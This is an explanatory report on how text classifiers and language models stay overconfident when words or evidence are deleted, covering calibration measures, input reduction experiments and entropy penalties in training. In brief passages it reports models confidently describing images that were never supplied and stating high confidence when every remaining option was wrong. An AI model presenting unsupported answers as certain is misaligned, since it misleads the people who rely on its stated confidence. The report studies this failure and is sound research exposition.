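# Training models to be less confident when important words are missing, and what it costs on ordinary inputs

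## What do confidence, calibration and an important word mean?

A text classifier is a program that reads text and assigns it one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, or true or false for a claim. Most classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from thousands of examples that people have labelled. The network outputs a probability with each label, and people often use it to decide what to do next. A fact-checking service might publish a verdict with a probability of 99% and send one with 60% to an editor. This process is unreliable if the probability stays at 99% after someone deletes the words that justified the verdict, as happens with many classifiers. Since 2018, researchers have tried to correct this in training, for example by penalising confident answers to text with important words missing. The correction can have side effects on intact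 text.

### Four tasks

Most of the experiments use one of four tasks.

In natural language inference, the model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. The usual dataset is SNLI, and experimenters tend to delete words only from the hypothesis.

In fact verification, the model reads a claim and some evidence, then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does not settle it. The FEVER and VitaminC datasets draw on Wikipedia. CovidFact contains claims about Covid-19, and its false claims are true ones with one key word replaced.

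In extractive question answering, the model reads a paragraph and a question and picks out the part of the paragraph that answers the question. It chooses the first and last words of the answer, so it has a confidence for each choice. The usual dataset is SQuAD.

In sentiment classification, the model labels a text, typically a film review, as positive or negative. It receives no second text that could supply the information an experimenter deletes.

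### Confidence and entropy

A classifier computes a raw score for each label. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. This gives positive numbers that add up to 1, called the output distribution. Confidence is the largest of these numbers, the probability that the model gives to the answer it picks. If a fact-verification model outputs 0.90 for "supported", 0.07 for "refuted" and 0.03 for "not enough information", its confidence is 0.90.

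Entropy describes the whole distribution:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y), summed over all labels y.

Entropy is 0 when one label has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log K for K labels, when all labels are equally likely. The distribution above has an entropy of 0.39 (with natural logarithms), against a maximum of 1.10 for three labels. High confidence tends to go with low entropy, but two distributions with the same confidence can have different entropies. For example, the entropy of (0.6, 0.4, 0) is 0.67 and that of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) is 0.95.

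For models that write text, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes the probabilities a model assigns to its output, the confidence it writes out when asked ("I am 80% sure"), and hedges or refusals. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. In this report, "confidence" on its own means the probability, and "stated confidence" means a percentage that the model writes out.

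### Calibration and how to measure it

Whether anyone should rely on a confidence of 0.8 depends on how often such answers turn out right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put the ideal this way: out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. The same has to hold at every other level:

P(answer correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

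Calibration is how closely the two sides of this equation agree. It is a property of many predictions, since a single answer is either right or wrong.

The expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the disagreement. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin m by its share nₘ/N of the predictions:

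ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|.

Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through nine predictions by a classifier of cats, dogs and toads, using five bins of equal width. Two bins are empty. The other three are these:

| Bin | Confidences | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.58, 0.51 (wrong) | 0.545 | 0.50 | 0.045 | 2/9 |
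| 0.6–0.8 | 0.78, 0.70, 0.64, 0.63 (wrong) | 0.688 | 0.75 | 0.063 | 4/9 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.92 (wrong), 0.85, 0.83 | 0.867 | 0.67 | 0.200 | 3/9 |

The weighted gaps are 0.010, 0.028 and 0.067, so the ECE is about 0.104. Many papers report ECE multiplied by 100, which here would be 10.4. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0.

ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. With ten bins instead of five, the same nine predictions give 0.176, or 0.236 if the answer at exactly 0.70 goes into the higher of its two possible bins. Thousands of predictions make the figure steadier, though modern models' confidences crowd into the last few bins, which then largely determine the result. ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. In the table the model is overconfident at the top and underconfident in the middle, and both count as error. *Confidence Calibration in Large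 Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports mean confidence minus accuracy, which is 0.049 for the nine animals.

A model can have a low ECE and still not be useful. If seven of ten pictures show cats, a model that answers "cat" every time with a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of 0. Evaluating a training method therefore requires looking at accuracy as well as ECE.

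Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were overconfident. An older five-layer image classifier had an average confidence that matched its accuracy. A 110-layer classifier was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Michael and colleagues found the same problem in eleven language models from 2024 and 2025, which stated an average confidence of 88% but were right 79% of the time. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and were underconfident on the easiest ones. High accuracy does not guarantee good calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

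### Ordinary and degraded inputs

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if it is unlike that data. An ordinary input is in-distribution and undamaged. A degraded input has had words or other information deleted, masked or scrambled.

A sentence with words missing is usually out-of-distribution. Few training sets contain questions like "Where did practice Super?", though some shortened phrases are still good English, such as "a brilliant film" without "brilliant". Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give an extreme case. Suppose BERT, a 2018 language model that many of these experiments use, learns to classify the sentiment of single words, and an experimenter then replaces the word with the mask symbol, a placeholder for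 a hidden word. That input never occurred in this training. The model will still output a probability distribution, but it will depend more on arbitrary factors, such as the random numbers from which training started, than on the labelled examples.

Hase and colleagues also measured how much the method of removing words matters. They removed the same randomly chosen words in five ways, including deleting them, replacing them with the mask symbol, and setting their numerical representations to zero. On film-review sentences, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zeros than with the mask symbol. Both methods removed the same words, so the difference must come from how unfamiliar the remaining input was to the model. A drop in accuracy or confidence on degraded text therefore reflects both lost information and unfamiliar form.

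Current language models are also vulnerable to this kind of damage. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) removed articles, prepositions, conjunctions and similar words from questions before giving them to eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy fell even at this mildest level, although few readers would call the missing words important and a telegram would leave most of them out. Under the harshest cuts, accuracy collapsed.

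### What makes a word important

An important word is one whose removal should change the model's answer or lower its confidence. Researchers can identify such words by measuring how each word affects the model's output or by asking people which words justify the answer, and the two methods may pick different words.

In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) measured the importance of words in film-review sentences by erasing them one at a time and recording the change in the log-probability of the correct label. For one of their networks, "masterpiece" scored highest, followed by "sweetest" and "dreadful". Some words had negative scores, which means the network did better without them. One was "bonehead" in the positive phrase "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".

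Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, define importance by the label the model picks, whether or not it is correct. For a sentence x and the label y that the model picks for it, the leave-one-out importance of the word xᵢ is

g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ),

where f is the model's probability and x₋ᵢ is the sentence without that word. If the probability of y falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the word scores 0.30.

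Leave-one-out is slow, because a sentence of n words needs n extra runs of the model. The gradient gives a cheaper estimate. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding eᵢ, and the gradient says how quickly the output probability changes as those numbers change. The product

eᵢ · ∂f(y | x)/∂eᵢ

estimates the fall in probability if the embedding shrank to zero, on the assumption that the probability changes along a straight line. One forward and one backward pass through the network score every word at once. Feng and colleagues found that the shortcut selected the same words for removal as the full search. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2023), in *Revisiting Pathologies of Neural Models under Input Reduction*, use a variant: they take the gradient of the training loss and rank words by its length, which measures sensitivity and ignores whether the word helps or hurts.

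These scores are less stable than a heatmap of highlighted words suggests, because a word's score depends on the other words in the input and can change completely when one of them is removed. Feng and colleagues computed leave-one-out scores for the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" When they removed "contest", "advertisement" had the highest score, but when they also removed "QuickBooks", its score became the lowest.

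People can mark the important words without using the model. In *ERASER* (2019), DeYoung, Jain and colleagues brought together seven datasets in which people had highlighted the passages that justify each label. Agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.71 for film reviews, 0.74 for natural language inference and 0.85 for FEVER, though the FEVER figure comes from only 24 documents. People agree less on harder material, such as the climate claims in Brandl and Eberle's *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024), where three annotators marked evidence for and against each claim and agreement averaged 0.36. Human marking is therefore an imperfect standard, but it is based on the meaning of the text. The gradient-based scores that Brandl and Eberle computed for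 language models such as Gemma 3 and Qwen3 tended to favour structural and formatting tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

### Where the model and the reader disagree

Feng and colleagues give an example from SQuAD that shows how much the two can differ. The paragraph is about the two American football teams in a Super Bowl. The Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility, and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The question asks where the Broncos practised. The experimenters repeatedly delete the word with the lowest gradient score, and after each deletion the model still answers Stanford University.

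| Question at this step | Confidence in start and end of answer | Word to delete next |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91, 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94, 0.90 | the |
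| Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 | Where |
| did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 | |

The first word removed is "Broncos". Without it, a reader can't tell which team the question is about, and the paragraph contains two equally good answers. Yet the model's confidence in the start of the answer rises by 0.02, so the leave-one-out importance of "Broncos" for that choice is negative. The confidence drops only when "Where" is removed, five deletions after the question became unanswerable.

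The model was a question-answering network from before BERT, but Kruengkrai and Yamagishi found similar cases with RoBERTa, a 2019 model closely related to BERT. In one CovidFact claim, the makers of the Raspberry Pi computer are about to "avoid" ventilators for coronavirus victims, while the evidence describes them increasing production to help supply ventilators. RoBERTa correctly answers "refuted". Deleting "avoid", the word that makes the claim false, lowers its confidence only from 0.989 to 0.986.

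### Deleting unimportant words and deleting important ones

The table shows input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the word that the model scores as least important for as long as the prediction stays the same. Other experiments delete the words with the highest scores, or the words that people have marked. Both procedures produce short, odd sentences, so their results are easy to mix up, but the model should behave in opposite ways in the two cases.

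When a deleted word is unimportant, a good model keeps its answer and most of its confidence. Input reduction deletes words but stops before the model's answer changes, so accuracy on the reduced inputs always equals accuracy on the originals, and an unchanged answer is not evidence of a good model. A good model should end up with a fragment that a person could still answer, such as "Where Broncos practice?". The remaining words should justify the model's confidence, and we can't determine whether they do from the model's own scores.

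A model's confidence should fall when an important word is deleted. DeYoung and colleagues define two measures based on this idea, which apply to any set of words thought to be important. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the probability of the original answer when those words are removed, and it should be large. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept, and it should be small. If the words are chosen by the model's leave-one-out scores, removing them is almost guaranteed to cause some drop, because a word scores high when deleting it lowers the probability. Words that people marked make a stricter test, provided the annotators marked all the evidence. If a long review praises a film in five places, it can be correct for a model to stay confident after one of them is removed.

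How far confidence should fall depends on how much the remaining text bears on the answer. If none of it does, a calibrated model can do no better than to give each label a probability equal to its frequency, which is 50% each for two equally common labels. Usually some relevant information remains. With "Broncos" removed, for example, the paragraph still names two practice grounds, and a good model would divide its probability between them.

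## How confident do models stay when words are removed, and is that confidence wrong?

The Broncos example is typical of how neural networks behaved in 2018. Feng and colleagues applied input reduction to the questions in SQuAD, the hypotheses in SNLI, and the questions in VQA, a dataset about photographs. To find the shortest fragment that kept the model's answer, they let the search delete any of the five lowest-scoring words and follow several shortened versions at once.

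On average, 2.3 words of a SQuAD question survived, 1.5 words of an SNLI hypothesis and 2.3 words of a VQA question. Confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI, and on VQA it rose. Here is one example from each dataset:

| Dataset | Original text | What remains | Model's answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | What did Tesla spend Astor's money on? | did | Colorado Springs experiments | 0.78 → 0.91 |
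| SNLI | Two man is dancing on the street | dancing | contradiction | 0.977 → 0.706 |
| VQA | What color is the flower? | flower? | yellow | 0.827 → 0.819 |

People did much worse on the fragments than on the originals. For each task, the experimenters took 200 examples that the model had answered correctly, then showed the originals to one group of crowd workers and the fragments to another.

| Dataset | People's score, original text | People's score, reduced text |
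|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.58 | 31.72 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 |

F1 measures the word overlap between the worker's answer and the reference answer. The other figures are percentages of correct answers.

The SNLI results are less clear-cut than those for SQuAD. Averaged over the three labels, people's accuracy fell from 69% to 47%. Guessing without any information from the fragments would average 33%, even if the guesser favoured one label, because gains on that label would be offset by losses on the others. People therefore still learned something from the fragments, so some of a model's confidence would be justified.

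Feng and colleagues also showed workers two shortened versions of each original, equal in length, one produced by input reduction and the other by deleting words at random. The workers' preferences split fairly evenly, with shares between 42% and 62%, so the words kept by input reduction looked little better to them than a random selection.

### Sorted, shuffled and halved sentences

Input reduction searches for damage that leaves the answer unchanged, so it can't show how often a model keeps its answer when the damage isn't chosen that way. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, damaged text in nine fixed ways, whether or not the model's answer changed. Some of these transformations put the words in alphabetical, reverse or random order. One deleted the half of the tokens with the lowest gradient scores, and others replaced that half with random tokens or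 copies of a high-scoring one. Another used a crude statistical translation system to generate word salad. Crowd workers called 80% to 100% of the results incomprehensible, depending on the transformation, compared with 8% of intact sentences.

The researchers tested RoBERTa on five datasets: SNLI and MNLI for natural language inference, QQP and MRPC for judging whether two texts are paraphrases, and SST-2 for film-review sentiment. All figures below are percentages.

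| | MNLI | SNLI | QQP | MRPC | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, intact text | 87.31 | 90.87 | 90.70 | 89.46 | 94.04 |
| Confidence, intact text | 98.27 | 98.38 | 98.89 | 98.40 | 99.75 |
| Confidence, average over transformations | 94.63 | 92.46 | 98.78 | 97.77 | 99.13 |
| Confidence, half the tokens deleted | 94.01 | 93.96 | 99.20 | 97.31 | 99.32 |
| Answer unchanged, half the tokens deleted | 69.4 | 72.7 | 80.4 | 76.7 | 82.5 |
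| Confidence if all labels were equally likely | 33.33 | 33.33 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |

On QQP, deleting half the tokens made the model slightly more confident than it was on intact text. Crowd workers were asked to label damaged MNLI examples, reconstructing the text as best they could. They got 35% right, compared with 77% for intact examples. On SST-2, they got 49% of damaged examples right, compared with 83% of intact ones.

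These figures prove that the models were overconfident, even if we judge each answer by the label of the intact text. When half the tokens of the MNLI examples were removed, 69.4% of the answers stayed the same. A changed answer can be right only where the original answer was wrong, and 12.7% of the original answers were wrong. Accuracy on the halved text was therefore at most 82.1%, while confidence was 94.0%. By the same calculation, confidence was at least 9 points above accuracy on each of the other four datasets.

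Ten other models of the period behaved similarly to RoBERTa, keeping between 67% and 76% of their answers on MNLI, on average across the transformations. The larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa kept slightly more than the smaller ones. Gupta and colleagues also tried label smoothing and focal loss, two training methods that discourage extreme probabilities. Both improved calibration on intact MNLI text, roughly halving RoBERTa's ECE, but the share of unchanged answers on damaged text moved by less than two points.

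### Measurements from 2026

More recent experiments test models that answer from a prompt, without task-specific training. Van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, cut SQuAD paragraphs short and asked GPT-4o mini each question ten times. Confidence was the share of the ten answers that matched the most common one. On 148 questions that the model could answer reliably only with the paragraph, accuracy fell to 0.05 as the text was removed, while confidence fell only to 0.52.

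Part of that gap comes from the way van Buuren measured confidence. If a model divided its probability evenly among four answers, its most common answer would still turn up 4.2 times in ten on average, so the measured confidence would be 0.42 rather than 0.25. The sampling settings also favoured the more likely answers. On the other hand, the 148 questions exclude 41 of the 400 in the full sample because the model gave the same wrong answer to them every time once the paragraph was removed. Its confidence on those 41 stayed at 1, while its accuracy was 0.

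Confidence also falls less than accuracy when the information is contradictory. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) wrote 255 questions about things, such as a guitar, that a model could recognise from a video, a sound recording or a text. They then replaced one, two or all three of these sources with material about something else. The model could decline to answer, and human annotators judged that it should in about 98% of cases where all three were replaced. The table gives results for five of the ten models, without step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy includes correct refusals.

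| Model | Accuracy, nothing replaced (%) | Accuracy, all replaced (%) | Confidence, nothing replaced (%) | Confidence, all replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 96.5 | 60.0 | 99.7 | 96.9 |
| Qwen3o-Instruct | 91.0 | 65.1 | 94.9 | 80.5 |
| Uni-MoE-2 | 88.6 | 43.5 | 91.8 | 68.1 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 91.0 | 16.1 | 93.2 | 72.8 |
| Phi-4 | 85.5 | 19.6 | 91.7 | 72.4 |

Confidence fell, and fell considerably for most of these models, but accuracy fell faster. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, six of the eight with available probabilities stayed close to 100% confident at every level of damage. This is probably because the final answer follows from the reasoning the model has already written, so the answer's probability no longer reflects doubt about the video, sound or text.

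Some tests leave out the evidence altogether. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about images without attaching them. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 described the missing image, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time on average. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah and Haque (2026) found that 14 vision-language models, which take both images and text, gave such unsupported answers 57% to 75% of the time. Both papers count answers that show no doubt and don't measure probabilities, but users see only the answers.

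*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) measured models' stated confidence on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. The experiment replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

| Model | Stated confidence, original options (%) | Stated confidence, correct option removed (%) | Chose "insufficient information" (%) |
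|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81 | 69 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 91 | 86 | 38 |
| GPT-4o mini | 90 | 87 | 37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 91 | 97 | 16 |
| Mistral 7B | 99 | 100 | 24 |

The low rates in the last column are weaker evidence than they look. The question lost no words, so a doctor who knows the answer has sufficient information and can see that the answer isn't on the list. "None of these" would have been a fairer option. The confidence figures are harder to excuse, because every remaining medical option was wrong. Only GPT-5's confidence fell by more than five points, and Llama's and Mistral's rose. Llama's stated confidence of 97% did not reflect its uncertainty, since the probability of its chosen option averaged just 28%, barely above the 25% of a blind guess among four options.

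In another part of the study, the researchers warned the models that clinical details might be missing, without removing any. Confidence hardly changed, which they count as a failure. But accuracy hardly changed either, so there was little reason for confidence to fall.

Some evidence suggests that models do become less confident when information is missing. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 nano on 45 invented cases in which it had to choose between Alzheimer-type decline and cognitive problems caused by depression. The model's stated confidence averaged 81% on cases with clear evidence and 71% on cases that lacked something, such as test results or a relative's account. Its accuracy on the incomplete cases was 94%, excluding those too ambiguous to have a right answer, so it was underconfident. In all 45 trials with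 incomplete cases, it also correctly reported that it needed more information. The experiment was small, and the prompt asked whether more information was needed, which may have drawn attention to the gap.

Developers' results suggest that newer models detect missing information more often. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's test results for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a score of 93.8% on tests with missing context, against 80.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that responds with questions when the answers could change the outcome. These results don't show whether confidence falls as much as accuracy when such a model answers anyway.

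### What would a correct output be?

To call a model's confidence wrong, we need some idea of what the model should do when words are removed. Researchers have proposed four answers: give every label equal probability, match the label frequencies in the dataset, match the distribution of labels given the remaining words, or refuse to answer.

If 70% of the claims in a dataset are false, a model that sees only an empty claim and irrelevant evidence should give "refuted" a probability of 0.7, and equal probabilities would be underconfident. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless treat equal probabilities as the ideal, and both their remedy and Feng and colleagues' push models toward them.

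Predicting the label frequencies avoids this error but doesn't use any information left in the input. These predictions can have an ECE of 0, like the classifier that always answers "cat", and still be wrong for particular fragments. For example, a review reduced to the word "brilliant" is much more likely to be positive than the average review.

The distribution of labels given the remaining words doesn't have this problem. For a fragment x̃, it gives each label y the probability

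P(y | x̃) = Σ P(y | x) P(x | x̃), summed over all intact texts x that could have left this fragment.

This output is the average of the labels of every text the fragment could have come from, weighted by how likely each text is to be the source. If it gives "positive" a probability of 0.8, then 80% of the texts behind such fragments are positive, which is what calibration requires. The output is therefore calibrated by definition, for every fragment and any kind of damage. When the fragment contains no evidence about the label, the output equals the label frequencies, and if all labels are also equally common, it gives each the same probability. Other fragments could also produce an even split, for example one with equally strong evidence for both sides.

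van Buuren draws a similar comparison with multiple imputation, a statistical method that fills in missing data several times and carries the differences between the versions into the final uncertainty. On this view, uncertainty should grow as more information goes missing. That is true on average, but not for every deletion. Deleting "bonehead" from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" removes a misleading word, and a model may reasonably become more confident.

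The formula also shows that the right probability depends on *how* the words went missing. Suppose 60 reviews read "a brilliant film" and 40 read "a dreadful film". If every adjective is deleted, 60% of the "a film" fragments come from positive reviews. If the adjective is deleted from all the negative reviews but only half of the positive ones, the same fragment comes from 30 positive and 40 negative reviews, so the right probability of "positive" is 43%. Training on text damaged in one way therefore teaches the model probabilities that may be wrong for other kinds of damage.

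Whether the model's confidence is wrong also depends on where the questions come from. In one of van Buuren's examples, GPT-4o mini had to say what "AFC" stands for. Without the paragraph, which is about American football, it gave some form of "Asian Football Confederation" all ten times. That is wrong for this SQuAD question, but it might well be the best guess if a random person asked.

Refusal is a decision, whereas the other candidates are sets of probabilities. Suppose a right answer gains one point, a wrong one loses c points and a refusal scores zero. A model with a probability p of being right should then answer only if p > c/(1 + c). With c = 4, the threshold is 0.8. If wrong answers lose no points, a model scores best by always answering, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that most leaderboards are scored this way. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions,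 GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the time and the older o4-mini 1%. A model that can refuse still needs calibrated confidence, because the threshold is only as reliable as the model's estimate of p.

Another argument for refusal is that a damaged input may have no correct label at all. Gupta and colleagues hold that a shuffled hypothesis neither follows from the premise nor contradicts it, because it isn't a sentence. In the SNLI example above, the premise describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street. The full hypothesis, about two men, contradicts it, but the fragment "dancing", if it means anything, agrees with it. So "contradiction" is the right label for the original hypothesis but not for the fragment. The formula above assumes that we want the original's label. This seems reasonable for text that lost words by accident, since the user wants to know about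 the original. If nobody can say what the original was or how the damage happened, refusal is the better choice.

### Retraining a model on the fragments

If fragments that look like nonsense can predict the label, some of the confidence is justified. To test this, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi applied input reduction to the claims in three fact-verification datasets, leaving the evidence intact and keeping each original claim's correct label. They then trained a new RoBERTa model on the reduced claims and tested it on reduced claims it hadn't seen. For comparison, they built a dataset that replaced each reduced claim with the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

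| Training claims | Test claims | CovidFact accuracy (%) | FEVER accuracy (%) | VitaminC accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 82.7 | 96.2 | 94.2 |
| Reduced | Reduced | 81.4 | 94.1 | 90.7 |
| Random | Random | 74.8 | 79.4 | 72.2 |
| Original | Random | 56.9 | 64.3 | 62.4 |

A model trained and tested only on reduced claims was almost as accurate as one that used full claims, even on VitaminC, where the reduced claims were about two tokens long. The advantage over random tokens was 7 points on CovidFact, 15 on FEVER and 19 on VitaminC, so the remaining words carried information that random words did not. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi conclude that reduced claims contain valid statistical patterns, even though people can't make sense of the claims.

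The experiment probably overstates how much information the fragments would carry if they had arisen in some other way, because what survives input reduction depends on the original model's answer. On CovidFact, supported claims kept 11.9 tokens on average and refuted ones 3.1, so a new model could learn a lot from length alone. The random claims have the same lengths, so comparing against them controls for length, but not for which words remain. For example, if input reduction tends to keep "not" in refuted claims and delete it from supported ones, a new model could use "not" to recover the first model's verdict, even if the word was originally equally common in both kinds of claim.

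Input reduction leaves accuracy unchanged, so a model that stays as confident on the reduced claims as it was on the originals is also about as well calibrated as before. On CovidFact, the original model's ECE was 15.2 on full claims and 10.5 on reduced ones. Staying confident on these fragments, the behaviour that alarmed Feng and colleagues, is therefore not strictly a calibration error. It would be one if the same fragments had been produced in a way that didn't depend on the model's answer.

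The random claims are a fairer test of such damage. The original model was right on 57% to 64% of them, with an ECE of 34.5 on CovidFact, 27.8 on FEVER and 23.4 on VitaminC. On CovidFact, nearly all of this error must be overconfidence, because there are two labels and confidence can't fall below 50%. Models trained on the random claims did 10 to 18 points better, so the original model used the remaining information poorly as well as being too sure of its answers.

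### Should a model use patterns that people can't see?

Kruengkrai and Yamagishi suspect that many of the patterns are artefacts of how people built the dataset. Annotators usually alter a true claim to produce the other labels, and the alterations leave traces. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier research which found that words like "animal" and "outdoors" tend to go with entailment in SNLI. A model that relies on such words will do well on test data from the same annotators but may fail on claims that someone else wrote.

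Two later findings show how accurate a model can be when it relies on such patterns. Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa on film-review sentences with the words in random order, and it then classified 91.97% of intact sentences correctly, compared with 94.04% after normal training. Asadi and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed every frontier model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Even if its confidence were perfectly calibrated on that benchmark, the model would be useless for diagnosis, because it would give the same answer for two patients with the same question and different X-rays. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) makes the related point that accuracy hides this failure, since an answer given without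 the evidence can still be correct.

Not all such patterns are artefacts, though. The shuffled film reviews still contain words like "brilliant" and "dreadful", which express an opinion in any order. Some short fragments also deserve a confident answer. FEVER claims labelled "not enough information" shrank to 1.9 tokens on average, and that label is a good verdict on a two-token claim. Some tasks can also lose many words before the answer becomes uncertain. When Adeyemi and colleagues compressed questions to the second of their four levels, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 46.9% on school mathematics problems but rose from 79.4% to 83.2% on yes-or-no reading questions.

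VitaminC is designed to remove artefacts. Its evidence is edited so that the same claim is true in one example and false in another, so a claim's wording reveals little about its label. Yet the retrained model was right 90.7% of the time. It must have compared the surviving tokens with the evidence, inferred the first model's verdict from which tokens survived, or both. The first is what a fact-checking model should do, even with only two tokens, but the second would be of no use outside the experiment. The published results can't separate these explanations. Reducing claims without reference to the model's answer, for instance by keeping the words that annotators marked, would help.

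Whether a model should use a pattern depends mostly on whether the pattern will hold where people use the model. If most of the claims that reach a fact-checking service are false, it is sound to lean towards "refuted" when a claim is unclear. If "refuted" merely goes with short claims in one dataset, leaning that way can cause errors elsewhere that test data from that dataset won't reveal. It also matters what users take the confidence to mean. An editor who reads "refuted, 95%" will assume that the evidence contradicts the claim. If the figure reflects how annotators write false claims instead, it misleads the editor even when it is calibrated.

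This makes it hard to say what a training method should aim for. Pushing the model towards equal probabilities is reasonable when the text has lost nearly everything relevant, and the results on random claims show that ordinary training leaves models much too confident. But when the remaining words still give some evidence about the label, the same training makes the model less confident than it should be. It may also weaken the model's use of those words in intact text. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi found that training with reduced claims could harm calibration on ordinary inputs.

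## How does a penalty on confidence in degraded inputs work?

Ordinary training gives a classifier no guidance about damaged text. Every training example is intact and comes with a label, and the loss falls whenever the network makes that label more probable. In 2018, Feng and colleagues added damaged texts without labels, on which the loss falls when the network spreads its probability more evenly. Their procedure has three steps:

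1. Train a classifier on intact, labelled examples in the usual way.
2. Run input reduction on every training example, and keep all the shortest fragments that the search finds.
3. Continue training the same classifier on the intact examples and the fragments together.

Step 3 minimises this loss:

L = −Σ log p(y | x) − λ Σ H(p(· | x̃)).

The first sum is the usual cross-entropy over the intact inputs x and their correct labels y, which is small when the correct labels have high probability. The second sum runs over the fragments x̃, and H is the entropy of the output distribution. The penalty weight λ sets how much the entropy counts. Because of the minus sign in front of λ, minimising the loss maximises the entropy.

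Papers print the sign of the entropy term differently, so anyone who implements the penalty should check it. Feng and colleagues write the objective as a quantity to maximise, so both of their terms have a plus sign. Gupta and colleagues also put a plus sign in front of the entropy, but in a loss that training minimises. Minimising this loss as printed would make the model more confident on damaged text, but their results show that they trained it to be less confident.

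Suppose a network is trained on the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" and its fragment "Where did practice Super?" The cross-entropy term rewards a confident answer to the full question, and the entropy term rewards an undecided answer to the fragment. The network can satisfy both only if its confidence depends on a difference between the two texts. That difference could be the word "Broncos", as intended, but it could also be the question's length or its broken grammar. Ordinary data augmentation would instead add the fragment with its original label, which would teach the network to give the same answer with or without "Broncos".

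Feng and colleagues' implementation alternates two batches of intact examples with two batches of fragments. Each term of the loss has its own copy of Adam, an optimiser that divides its steps by the recent size of the gradients. Multiplying the entropy term by a constant λ therefore changes the steps very little, so the value they report (0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI) is probably a poor measure of the penalty's strength.

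### From ordinary inputs to fragments

The penalty began as a way to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, took it from reinforcement learning, where rewarding entropy keeps a program from settling too early on one course of action. In their loss, both terms use the same intact input:

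L = −Σ log p(y | x) − λ Σ H(p(· | x)).

The aim was to prevent overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples too closely. Suppose a network sees a picture of a BMW and gives "Audi" a probability of one in a thousand and "carrot" one in a billion. Those small probabilities reflect something the network has learned about cars, which it may lose if training drives the probability of every wrong label towards zero.

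The penalty helped on several tasks. The error rate on small photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset) fell from 7.04% to 6.77%, and the error rate in recognising speech sounds fell from 23.2% to 22.0%. A language model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, fell from 78.4 to 74.7. In machine translation, the penalty did not help when the network also used dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

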